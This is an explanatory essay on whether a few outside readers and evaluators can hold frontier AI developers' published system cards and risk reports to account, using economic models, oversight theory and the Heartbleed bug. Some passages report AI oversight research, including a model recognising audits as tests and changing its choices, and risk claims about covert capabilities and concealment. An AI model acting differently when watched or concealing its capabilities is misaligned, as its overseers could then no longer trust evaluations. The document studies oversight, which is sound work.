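# Can transparency about frontier AI models rely on a few diligent outside verifiers?

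## What is published about frontier models, and who could check it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When one of these companies releases a model, it usually publishes a report on what the model can do, how staff tested it for dangers and which safeguards are in place. It can be two hundred pages long, and very few of the people who use the model or are affected by it will open the report.

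A common defence of relying on a few outside verifiers is that these experts will read developers' documents and raise the alarm if something is wrong, and that developers who expect such readers will write honestly to begin with. To judge this defence, we need to know what developers publish, who could check it, and what has to happen for a misleading sentence to have consequences for the company that wrote it.

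### What developers publish

The oldest kind of document is the model card, which describes a single AI model's intended uses, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and developers often cite their paper, according to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. A recent example is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which gives the essentials on the model, including known limitations, mitigations and safety performance. Google DeepMind summarises the results of its tests for severe dangers in its model cards and puts the full results in separate safety reports.

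Developers have mostly decided for themselves how much to disclose in a model card. Meta listed the sources of its LLaMA model's training data and the share from each, including 67 percent from a single web collection. For Llama 2, it mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". NTIA complained that gaps like this make it hard to distinguish what a developer is obscuring from what it does not know.

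A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a frontier model, covering its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under stricter and looser safeguards, runs past 200 pages, and much of it is specific. For example, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about acquiring a dangerous virus, and Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. The card also reports that two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it zero out of four.

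The same card discloses very little about other matters. It describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by AI models. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. For the previous generation, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. A system card can also change after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and six days later expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A change log records the edit, but people who read the card before then saw a less cautious version.

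A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are, given its safeguards. Anthropic publishes a system card with every release, but it publishes risk reports only at intervals, and each one covers all its models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the second is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic then lists ways the argument could fail, including the possibility that the models are better at concealment than it believes.

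The public gets a redacted version. In an earlier report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would expose commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify doing so. Anthropic's technical staff could read the missing passages, and the company planned to show them to some external reviewers. Everyone else has to trust Anthropic's judgement of the public benefit.

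A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which follows the common pattern, Google DeepMind identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further safeguards, sets out how it will detect them, and prepares mitigations. The framework sets rules, so a reader who wants to know whether a particular model has reached a level must look in the safety reports. The rules also change, and Google DeepMind lists four versions since May 2024.

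The last kind of publication is the released evaluation, a test whose questions, code, transcripts or scores are public so that others can inspect or rerun it. Stanford University's HELM Capabilities is one example. According to The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), the benchmark's makers published the prompt templates, model versions, metrics and a record for each prompt. They also found that scores from developers, official benchmark sources and outside leaderboards could conflict. A benchmark like this doesn't cover the developer's safeguards or reasons for releasing the model, and a test that anyone can repeat may still measure the wrong thing.

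California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act now require some of this publication. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework to show how it meets SB 53 and the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act.

### Who could check it

An outside verifier here means anyone, paid or unpaid, who checks a developer's claims and is not employed by that developer. Kinds of verifiers differ mainly in how much they can see.

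Volunteer readers and academics have only public material and what they learn by using the model as any customer can. Mowshowitz (2026) went through Anthropic's November system card section by section in a long newsletter post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz agreed that the model stays below the company's second threshold for biological weapons but objected to the company's decision on automated AI research. Academics more often study many documents at once. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The AI Research Center notes that the sections on evaluation and limitations were among those that developers least often filled in.

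Watchdog groups also work mostly from public documents, but they add comparisons between developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares seven developers. It lists more than ten evaluations on biological and chemical dangers for Claude 4 Opus, with the system card pages where they appear, and "None" for DeepSeek's R1.

Journalists start from the same documents, but they can also question the company and may have sources inside it. When Fortune (2025) asked Google DeepMind about a missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company responded. Google had promised governments that it would publish documents of this kind.

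Third-party evaluators see more. They are outside organisations that test models or review a developer's risk claims, usually by agreement with the developer. Of these, the nonprofit METR appears most often in Anthropic's recent documents. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible.

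Outside reviewers' access varies from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report. For an earlier review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic had shared further non-public material. The reviewers drew on it in concluding that the February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

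Embedded evaluators are third parties whose staff have nearly the same access inside a developer as its employees. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it will let a few outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. Deeper access makes a visible difference in METR's own work. In its short pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) referred readers who wanted the broader picture to another of its reports, which drew on "much more internal information".

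Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can also see more than the public. The institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2, and the system card has a section on the results. A state can receive material that a developer would never post online. NTIA's example was information about large training runs.

### Five conditions for accountability

A few verifiers can hold a developer to account only if five things happen. The developer must disclose the relevant fact, at least to the verifier; someone competent must read it; the claim must be one that an outsider can test; somebody must find the flaw and get a hearing; and someone with the power to change things must act. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply, and a series of fairly reliable steps can form an unreliable check. To take an invented figure, if each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier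 ones had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

In an invented example, a company called Larkfield releases a model called Tern and writes in the system card that Tern "refused 98 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks". The number is accurate, but Larkfield measured it in its own chat app, where a separate filter blocks suspicious requests. Tern refuses only about 70 percent of these requests when business customers connect to it directly, without the filter.

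**Disclosure.** The card has to mention somewhere that the tested version had a filter. In its real card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic commits to noting which of the two each test used, and a similar note would expose what Larkfield did. Without one, a reader has no reason to doubt the 98 percent, although a customer might still discover Tern's behaviour by chance while using it.

Larkfield's engineers surely know about the filter, and a dozen internal files may mention it, but that does not help anyone outside. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, warn that interested outsiders may not get to see even complete documentation, and that what a company does release may lack the most relevant details. A real gap of this kind turned up in November. Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 internally treated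 the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) pointed out that the card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Careful readers can notice a missing number that the developer has hinted at, but they are much less likely to discover a fact that the developer never mentioned. This is why Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approved of the August report only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

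**Competent reading.** Suppose Larkfield does mention the filter, in four words on page 140. A reader must get that far and also know that business customers get Tern without the filter. A virologist reading for the biology results would pass over the phrase, and a security expert with only an evening to spare might too, since the August risk report alone was 186 pages by Mowshowitz's count. The reader also has to connect the parts. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* says an outsider should be able to trace a measured behaviour to the safety claim, then to the mitigation and the remaining risk. With Tern, the reader can't get from the behaviour to the claim, because the behaviour belongs to one product and the claim seems to cover both.

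**Testability.** A security researcher who spots the phrase has a suspicion that she needs to test. She can buy direct access to Tern, but Larkfield has not released its test questions, so she writes 300 of her own and gets a refusal rate of 71 percent. Larkfield can reply that her questions were different from its own, and she cannot show otherwise. If the company had released the original questions, she could have run them and settled the dispute in an afternoon. A third-party evaluator with better access might settle it, but only if somebody had asked the evaluator to look. METR (2026) stated that its work on Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the fact that METR tested the model does not mean METR confirmed that it complies.

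After the researcher posts her result, it will matter only if it reaches people who buy, regulate or write about Tern, and if they believe her over Larkfield. Even facts that a developer publishes itself can get little attention. When Anthropic released its August risk report, most coverage led with a changed rating for misalignment risk, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious disclosure was in a later section, on biological and chemical weapons.

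An evaluator working under an agreement may face a different obstacle, since the developer can have a say over what is published. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's August report under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but in Tern's case such a veto would let Larkfield decide whether anyone heard about the 71 percent.

**Action.** Larkfield could correct the card or put the filter on the direct connection. If it does neither, a large customer could hold back a contract, or a regulator with the right powers could demand a correction. But even if everyone in the field reads the researcher's post and agrees with it, Tern could stay on sale with the 98 percent figure still in its card. Publicity puts pressure on a developer but doesn't guarantee a quick result. On April 2, 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that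 the missing Gemini model card was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published it when the article ran a week later.

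## When are a few careful checkers enough in theory?

The most developed argument for relying on a few diligent readers is the informed-minority hypothesis, which comes from an older debate among economists and lawyers about unread contracts. Hardly anybody reads the contract that comes with a washing machine or a piece of software, yet sellers don't always impose the harshest terms the law allows. One explanation is that a few buyers do read the contract, and sellers need their business, so they offer decent terms that everyone else gets too.

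### How readers protect people who don't read

The classic statement is Schwartz and Wilde's *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979). They thought American courts and legislatures should ask whether enough consumers shop around to make sellers compete for them. At the time, courts and legislatures tended to ask instead whether the typical consumer knew enough to choose well.

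They argue that a mass-market seller offers everybody the same deal because it costs too much to find out which buyers compare offers. If the seller makes that deal worse, it earns more from each buyer who doesn't notice but loses the buyers who do. When enough buyers notice, the losses outweigh the gains, so the seller keeps the better deal for everyone.

Senator Paul Douglas said that 10 percent of borrowers could police the credit market if they watched costs, and a national commission put the necessary share at between a third and a half, but neither explained the figure. Schwartz and Wilde later derived one, using electric clothes dryers as their example. Suppose each dryer has variable costs of $200, the competitive price is $400 (the other $200 covers fixed costs and a normal return), and buyers would pay up to $500. A shop that raises its price to $500 makes $300 per sale above its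 variable costs instead of $200, so it breaks even if it keeps two thirds of its customers. Only the customers who compare shops will leave. If they make up at least a third of the total, the increase doesn't raise profits, and everyone gets the dryer for $400.

In general, the competitive price holds if

X ≥ 1 − F / (s(L − v))

where X is the share of customers who compare, F is the shop's fixed costs, s is the output at which its average cost is lowest, L is the most that buyers will pay and v is the variable cost of one unit. In the example F/s is $200 and L − v is $300, which gives one third. Surveys from the period found that about 35 percent of people buying major appliances visited two or more shops, so Schwartz and Wilde thought such a market could well be competitive even though most of its customers knew only the price they paid.

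The share of buyers who must be informed depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If buyers were desperate enough for a dryer to pay $1,000, a shop charging that much could lose three quarters of its customers and still break even, so 75 percent of buyers would have to be informed. It is hard for a few careful buyers to protect others who would put up with almost anything.

Contract terms are harder to compare than prices, and Schwartz and Wilde conceded that some people who compare prices never look at the terms. Still, they thought sellers who compete on price would often end up competing on terms too. In the late 1950s the standard American car warranty was a page of obscure fine print. In the 1960s manufacturers began to compete on warranty coverage, though no law specified what they had to cover.

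### Why an AI developer is not a dryer shop

In the model, readers have power only through their purchases. Mowshowitz can cancel a subscription after reading a system card, but a reviewer at METR may not have one. Beyond that, they can influence the developer only through other people, such as customers, journalists, regulators or the developer's own staff. That may work very well, but it is a different mechanism, and the dryer calculation doesn't show how many critics it takes.

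Business customers fit the original argument better. Schwartz and Wilde suggested that many business markets were competitive enough because firms employ specialists to do their buying. A few of these customers can also account for a large share of revenue. If a bank's procurement team reads the card for Tern, the invented model from the previous section, and notices that the refusal rate depends on a filter the bank won't get, Larkfield could lose a contract worth as much as thousands of ordinary subscriptions.

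Those readers need another developer to switch to. The dryer model assumes many sellers, but only a few companies build frontier models, and Schwartz and Wilde noted that economists had no good model of a market with imperfect information and only a handful of firms. A bank that leaves Larkfield has to find a developer with a comparable model, stronger safeguards and test results it can compare with Larkfield's. Such test results may be the hardest to find, because developers test different things in different ways.

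The seller must also treat readers and non-readers alike, and the theory explains fairly well why an ordinary shop does so. Suppose a shop has 100 customers, and half of them are experts who can tell a good widget from a bad one that looks identical. If the shop puts out 50 of each, the experts want all 50 good ones, but the other customers pick at random and take about 25 of them. The shop runs short, and some experts leave for a competitor. If it puts out 75 good ones, demand for them rises to about 87, so it still runs short. Schwartz and Wilde concluded that shops would tend to specialise in one quality or the other, at different prices, because a shop where customers serve themselves can't sell good widgets to experts and bad ones to everyone else.

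They did not extend this to sales in which the seller gets to know the buyer, as with a new car. A developer falls between the two cases. It trains one model for millions of people, so building a safer one just for the readers would be expensive. But it can put different safeguards around the same model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and it can negotiate separately with a large customer. Larkfield could quietly give the bank a filter and leave the card as it is. The bank would then have no reason to complain, and its diligence would not help smaller customers.

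A more basic difficulty is that readers protect non-readers only if the two groups want the same thing. Everyone wants a cheaper dryer, but Tern's customers may not want it to refuse more requests, and the people at risk from a cyberattack may never have bought anything from Larkfield. Even if every customer read page 140, they might all be pleased with it, and the victims would be no better protected than if only a few customers had read it.

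Finally, a reader has to be able to judge the quality in question. Schwartz and Wilde mention in a footnote that buyers cannot judge some qualities even after using the product, such as whether a car needed the repair they paid for. Economists call these credence qualities, and none of the models that Schwartz and Wilde drew on covered them. Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities is of this kind, because a customer could use a model every day for a year and still not know whether the claim was true.

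### What happened when researchers counted the readers

The hypothesis was popular with judges and scholars for thirty years, but hardly anyone checked whether the minority existed. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of them read only a small part.

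An earlier version of the study, a working paper by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), gives more detail on a slightly smaller sample. A research company recruited a panel of American households whose computers recorded every page they visited and for how long. Many people visit a software company's website only for a manual or a patch, so the researchers tried three definitions of a shopper: someone who viewed two pages, someone who viewed five, and someone who started to check out. The choice of definition made little difference. Of the 3,534 visitors who reached a retailer's checkout during the month, six had opened the licence. Among all retail visits that included a look at the licence, the median look lasted 29 seconds. The average licence was about 2,300 words long, which takes eight to ten minutes to read.

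The researchers also checked whether shoppers learned about licences from other sources. They examined visits to 25 consumer and technology sites and found three shoppers who had looked at anything about licence terms.

To judge whether so few readers could still discipline a seller, Bakos and colleagues estimated that a year of maintenance and support, a term buyers value, costs the seller about 20 percent of the product's price. A seller that drops the term saves that amount on every sale and at worst loses every shopper who reads the licence. Dropping it is therefore profitable unless about a fifth of shoppers read the licence and would refuse to buy, which is about 200 times the share of readers the researchers observed.

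Making licences more prominent barely increased how many buyers read them. Marotta-Wurgler (2011), in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, compared licences behind a link at the bottom of a page with licences that buyers had to accept by clicking "I agree" beside the text. Across 81 retailers, the more prominent kind raised readership by roughly 0.36 percentage points. She concluded that people could easily get to the contract but expected too little benefit from reading it. Publishing a system card in a more visible place would probably do little to increase readership for the same reason.

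These studies are strong evidence against the idea that readers' purchases keep software licences fair. The setting favoured this idea, since an online shopper can compare two licences in a few clicks. But the studies do not show that the licences were unfair. Bakos and colleagues cite an analysis of 647 licences in which almost all were harsher on buyers than the law's default rules, though many were less harsh than the law allows. Marotta-Wurgler reports that sellers who revealed their terms only after payment did not have more one-sided terms than other sellers. Something seems to restrain these companies, most likely concern for their reputation.

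Concern for its reputation can restrain a company even when very few people read its terms. In February 2009 a consumer site noticed that Facebook had changed its terms of use to its users' disadvantage, the national press picked up the story, and Facebook changed the terms. Bakos and colleagues describe this case in a footnote, and add that such publicity is no help with hundreds of obscure software sellers whose terms no newspaper would write about. Frontier developers are much more like Facebook. The case is probably the best precedent for relying on a few outside verifiers, because the number of readers and who listens to them matter much more than their share of all customers. One reader in 1,000 customers is negligible to a shop, but a model with ten million users would have 10,000 such readers. However, anyone who read Facebook's terms could see the objectionable change, whereas a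 system card often doesn't show what is objectionable.

### Who would pay for the checking?

Reading a long safety report carefully takes days. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows why we can't assume that somebody will always put in that time.

The setting is a financial market. A trader can pay a cost c to learn something about a share's return, or just watch the price. Informed traders who learn good news buy the share, which raises its price, and other traders can guess the news from the rise. Suppose the other traders could infer everything the informed traders knew from the price. Paying for information would then bring no advantage, so everyone would stop paying. But then the price would contain no information, and a single trader who did pay could profit. Neither situation can last, so the market has no equilibrium.

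What rescues a real market is noise. In the model the supply of shares varies at random, so an uninformed trader who sees a high price can't be sure whether it reflects good news or scarce shares. Informed traders keep a small advantage, just large enough to repay the cost c. Grossman and Stiglitz calculated how much of their information stays out of the price:

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and the information that traders can buy, and the coefficient a measures how much traders dislike risk. The ratio n is the variance of the part of the return that traders can pay to learn, divided by the variance of the part that nobody can foresee. With invented values of n = 1 and ac = 0.05, the price leaves out about 11 percent of the information. If the cost of information, c, doubles, it leaves out about 22 percent. This share shrinks as information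 becomes cheaper or more precise, or as traders mind risk less, but with perfectly precise information the equilibrium disappears again.

Outside verifiers are less able than these traders to profit from what they find. An investor who finds something in a company filing can buy or sell before anyone else notices. A researcher who publishes a flaw in a system card benefits no more from the finding than people who never opened the card. Her reward has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from an employer, a grant, a fee paid by the developer or the respect of other researchers. A good reputation for system cards could even reduce funding for checks, because funders who believe that others check the cards thoroughly would see another check as a waste.

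The analogy is limited because traders in the model care only about money, while many people check AI developers because they are worried. Separate theories cover unpaid work, but their results are mixed.

### A larger crowd doesn't necessarily mean more checking

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) described a game in which one volunteer is enough to help a whole group. He related it to the psychological idea of diffusion of responsibility, where each bystander at an emergency leaves it to the others to act.

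Suppose N people could check a system card. If at least one does, they all get a benefit b, and each person who checks gives up c, which is smaller than b. Nobody knows what the others will do. A person alone would check, because b − c is more than zero, but with others around she is tempted to wait for someone else to do it.

In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each person must be indifferent between checking and waiting, since otherwise all of them would do the same thing and somebody would want to switch. Call q the probability that any one person does not check. Checking gives b − c for certain. Waiting gives b unless all N − 1 others wait too, which is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)). Setting the two equal gives

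c = b × q^(N−1), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

which is the formula in Diekmann (1993). The chance that nobody checks is q multiplied by itself N times, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table gives the results when checking costs a tenth of what it is worth to each person.

| Potential checkers | Chance that a given person checks | Average number who check | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.01 |
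| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | about 0.077 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.3 | about 0.1 |

As the group grows without limit, the chance that nobody checks rises towards c/b, here 0.1. A thousand qualified people produce about as many checkers as ten, and are slightly more likely to produce none. The outcome in a large group depends on the burden of checking relative to its benefit to each person. If the burden is half the benefit, a large group fails about half the time, and if it exceeds the benefit to any one person, no one checks. Reading 186 pages takes a lot of work, and an academic's personal benefit from a more honest card may be tiny, even where the benefit to society is very large.

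Small changes to the rules do not always help. In Bergstrom's *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (2012), several people may offer but only one has to do the work, and the chance that nobody acts still rises with the size of the group. Sharing the work is more promising. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) shows that a larger group can be more likely to act when the burden falls steeply as more people volunteer, provided that it is low enough to begin with. Readers who split up a system card by subject share the work in a similar way.

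The strongest objection to the theory is that people volunteer all the time. About 9.2 million Americans give blood each year, and thousands of programmers have worked unpaid on the Linux operating system. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) reports an experiment on why people volunteer. The researchers put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave $10 to all but one member of each group. Any member with $10 could give up a fixed sum, $1 in some sessions and $4 in others, and the member without money would then receive as much as the volunteer had left, $9 or $6. Subjects had 30 seconds to volunteer, and the first to do so paid. Someone who would rather leave it to others should wait until the last moment, so the researchers assumed that those who volunteered at the first possible instant wanted to do the good deed themselves.

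Such people made up between 15 and 36 percent of subjects, depending on the cost and on whether the experimenters announced who had paid. If 15 percent of potential checkers are like this, a group of ten has about a 20 percent chance of containing none, and a group of thirty has less than a 1 percent chance. A larger group is then much safer, the opposite of what Diekmann's model predicts.

How far this applies to system cards depends on how much checkers have to give up. When the price of helping rose from $1 to $4, the share of eager volunteers fell from 22 to 15 percent in the anonymous sessions and from 36 to 19 percent in the sessions with public recognition. Bergstrom and colleagues did not test whether people would give up a week of their time. The most famous models from the most famous companies will probably always attract some enthusiast, but it seems less likely that the same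 person will return for the fourth card of the year, or read the appendix.

A simpler solution is to decide in advance who will do the checking. Besides the equilibrium in which everyone takes a chance on someone else volunteering, the game has N others in which one particular person volunteers and the rest rely on her. Diekmann notes that groups usually can't reach these without coordination. A funder or regulator can provide it by appointing an evaluator for every release, but everyone then depends on what that one evaluator notices.

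### What several checkers catch together

Suppose each reader has a probability p of noticing a given flaw, and that readers miss things independently of one another. The chance that all n of them miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the chance that at least one reader finds the flaw is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, even though each reader alone would probably miss it. With ten readers, the chance is about 0.97. The hope that a handful of outsiders will be enough rests on this arithmetic.

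The number n should include only people who actually looked for the flaw, not everyone who could have. Heartbleed, a security hole in encryption code, remained there for two years even though anyone could read the code. The assumption that readers are independent is more fragile, because readers of system cards tend to have similar training, follow the same debates and read one another's posts. If five readers have exactly the same blind spots, together they catch only the 30 percent that one of them would catch. AI models make a first reading much less work, which reduces the cost c in Diekmann's game, but readers who all use the same model to read the card will share its mistakes.

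The most important correlated misses come from gaps in the documents themselves. Suppose that 40 percent of serious flaws leave no trace in anything the developer publishes, and that p = 0.3 applies only to the other 60 percent. Five readers will then find about 50 percent of all serious flaws (0.6 × 0.83), and ten will find 58 percent. Adding more readers can never raise the total above 60 percent, because the remaining flaws don't appear in the documents they read. The 40 percent is invented and nobody knows the true share, but any share above zero limits what readers can find, however many there are.

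Giving one evaluator internal access can therefore help more than adding public readers. Suppose the five readers are joined by an evaluator who sees internal material and has the same 0.3 chance of noticing any flaw, hidden or not. The group then finds 88 percent of the visible flaws and 30 percent of the hidden ones, or about 65 percent overall, which is more than any number of public readers could find. If Larkfield's card had left out the filter, one person with access to the test logs would have had a better chance of catching the omission than all the card's readers combined.

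The advantage shrinks if the evaluator can see only what the developer chooses to show or can't report what she finds. The public readers also still matter in the calculation, because the evaluator alone would find only 30 percent of what there is to find.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists have studied the same problem in government. The US Congress hands a lot of work to federal agencies and seems to spend little time checking on them. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that this needn't be neglect, because Congress can oversee agencies in two ways. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups find out what an agency is doing and complain about it, and then they respond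 to the complaints. Congress seemed idle because it mostly relied on fire alarms, which take far less of legislators' time.

Scholars disagreed about whether legislators could learn enough in this way. According to Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, some assumed that officials would systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a task amounted to giving it up. Others pointed to how much oversight Congress did and assumed that it was sufficient. Developers have a similar advantage in expertise over anyone who reads their documents.

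The argument for relying on a few outside verifiers is mainly a fire-alarm theory, in which governments and the public don't inspect every card but count on someone like Mowshowitz or an angry customer to speak up. This works only if someone is close enough to the problem to notice it and can report it easily, and if people with power believe the report and act on it. If several authorities could act, they face a volunteer's dilemma of their own, because each can leave the complaint for another to handle.

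Alarms work well for harms that are visible and individually small. If Tern helps with too many cyberattacks, some customer or victim will probably notice, and Larkfield can fix the problem after the first complaints. Alarms work much less well for a hidden capability, because nobody notices it until someone uses it, and by then the damage may be enormous.

A patrol is better for dangers like these, but it needs more support. Inspectors need access to the model and internal records, enough skilled staff to examine every important release, a budget that doesn't depend on finding a scandal, and the right to report bad news. Each US federal agency already has a similar inspector, its inspector general, whom the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, describes as an internal audit officer. An embedded evaluator at an AI company could do similar work if its agreement covers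 routine inspection and isn't limited to the questions the developer wants answered.

Patrols also miss problems. An evaluator with ten days and a list of tests will mostly find the problems those tests were designed to catch, while millions of users try things no evaluator would think of. A patrol that examined Tern only in Larkfield's chat app would confirm the 98 percent figure, and the inspectors might go back to test the direct connection only after a business customer complained.

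## How much expert review does published code get?

For decades, programmers have published their code and relied on strangers to check it, so software offers a long record of how well this works. Anyone may read the code of an open-source program, but potential reviewers face the same problems as potential readers of a system card: reading takes time, most of the benefit goes to others, and somebody else may already have looked.

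### What Linus's law assumes

Many programmers have been optimistic about this because of a maxim that the programmer Eric Raymond called Linus's law, after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Raymond's longer version, quoted in Meneely's *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), is that with enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone".

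The short version of Linus's Law suggests a crowd of people reading code, but the longer one describes people who run a program, hit a problem and work out together what went wrong. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) points out that Raymond's original lesson did not refer to visual inspection.

Both versions assume a lot. A program can have millions of users while nobody reads a particular file. Users notice when a program crashes, but a security hole usually causes them no trouble until somebody exploits it, so finding one takes a reader who knows what to look for. Microsoft adds that new code must not create problems faster than people solve the old ones. Raymond thought Linux proved the law, because such a complex system would otherwise have collapsed under its bugs. *Linus's Bystanders*, a blog post, replies that by 2006 Linux seemed to be gaining bugs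 faster than its developers fixed them. Linux survived anyway, and we can't infer from either observation how many people read its code.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free code library that websites, mail servers and many other services use to encrypt their connections. On December 31, 2011, its developers added a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still there. The first computer sends some data and a number giving its length, and the second sends the same data back.

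The code did not check that the stated length was right. An attacker could send a single byte, give its length as 65,000, and get back that byte followed by whatever was next to it in the other computer's memory. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) explains that each request could extract up to about 64 kilobytes, which might include passwords or the secret key that protected the whole site. The fix was a short check that discards a message if its stated length is greater than its real length.

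Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the code, had also co-written the technical standard for heartbeats. One OpenSSL developer, Stephen Henson, reviewed the code, and OpenSSL released it on March 14, 2012. In a statement quoted in The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014), Seggelmann said that the reviewer had not noticed the missing check either. The Register suggested that only these two people may have studied the code before other software makers adopted it.

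Two years later, on March 21, 2014, Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw while reviewing the source code. Google repaired its servers that day and told OpenSSL on April 1. The next day, engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, independently found the same flaw with a tool that sends a program malformed messages and checks the responses. OpenSSL announced the flaw and released the repair on April 7. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24 and 55 percent of popular sites with encrypted connections had been vulnerable, including at least 44 of the 100 most visited sites.

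OpenSSL had about 430,000 lines of code and a core team of four, only one of whom worked on it full time. It received about $2,000 a year in donations. Kamp, in *Quality Software Costs Money* (2014), calculated that this would pay a good programmer for about 20 hours, or roughly one hour for every 25,000 lines of code he put at more than half a million lines. That understates the attention the code got, because the team also earned money from consulting. But the team lacked people as well as money. When Heartbleed became public, the team had about $100,000 worth of signed contracts that nobody was working on, because the few qualified developers had no time left. Funders who want more expert checks of AI developers could also struggle to find enough qualified people.

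The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), complained that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and that none reviewed the code after its release. This looks like Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma on a huge scale. A large bank's own potential losses would probably have justified paying for a review, but the bank could also assume that Google or another bank had already done one.

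OpenSSL did get some review. Security researchers had published papers on other flaws in it, and people routinely ran automated tools over its code, but both the researchers and the tools missed Heartbleed. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, found that several leading commercial tools that search code for flaws would not have caught it, because OpenSSL's code was too convoluted for them to analyze. The one tool he found that would have caught it was free but hard to use. Ordinary tests were little help, since programmers mostly test whether a program handles correct input properly, and an attacker sends incorrect input. Tools that measure how much of the code the tests run can't detect a missing check. These misses were correlated, so a company that ran four of the commercial tools would have been no safer from Heartbleed than a company that ran one.

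On the other hand, outsiders did find Heartbleed. Mehta and Codenomicon did not need OpenSSL's permission to look. They found the flaw within two weeks of each other, by different methods, which suggests that it was not especially hard to find for people with the right skills and enough time. They may also have found it before criminals did. Durumeric and colleagues examined traffic recorded at four sites and found no attacks before the announcement, though the first came less than a day after it. Traffic from four sites can't rule out a targeted attack elsewhere, but a defender of small groups of verifiers could fairly count Heartbleed as a late success.

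Finding the flaw did not get it repaired everywhere. The 500 most popular sites were safe within two days, but 3 percent of popular encrypted sites were still vulnerable almost two months later, despite worldwide news coverage. Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues began writing to the operators of machines that were still vulnerable, in two waves so that they could compare operators they had contacted with those they had not. Contact raised the rate of repair by 47 percent, so evidently many operators had not acted until someone wrote to them.

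### What reviewers catch when they look

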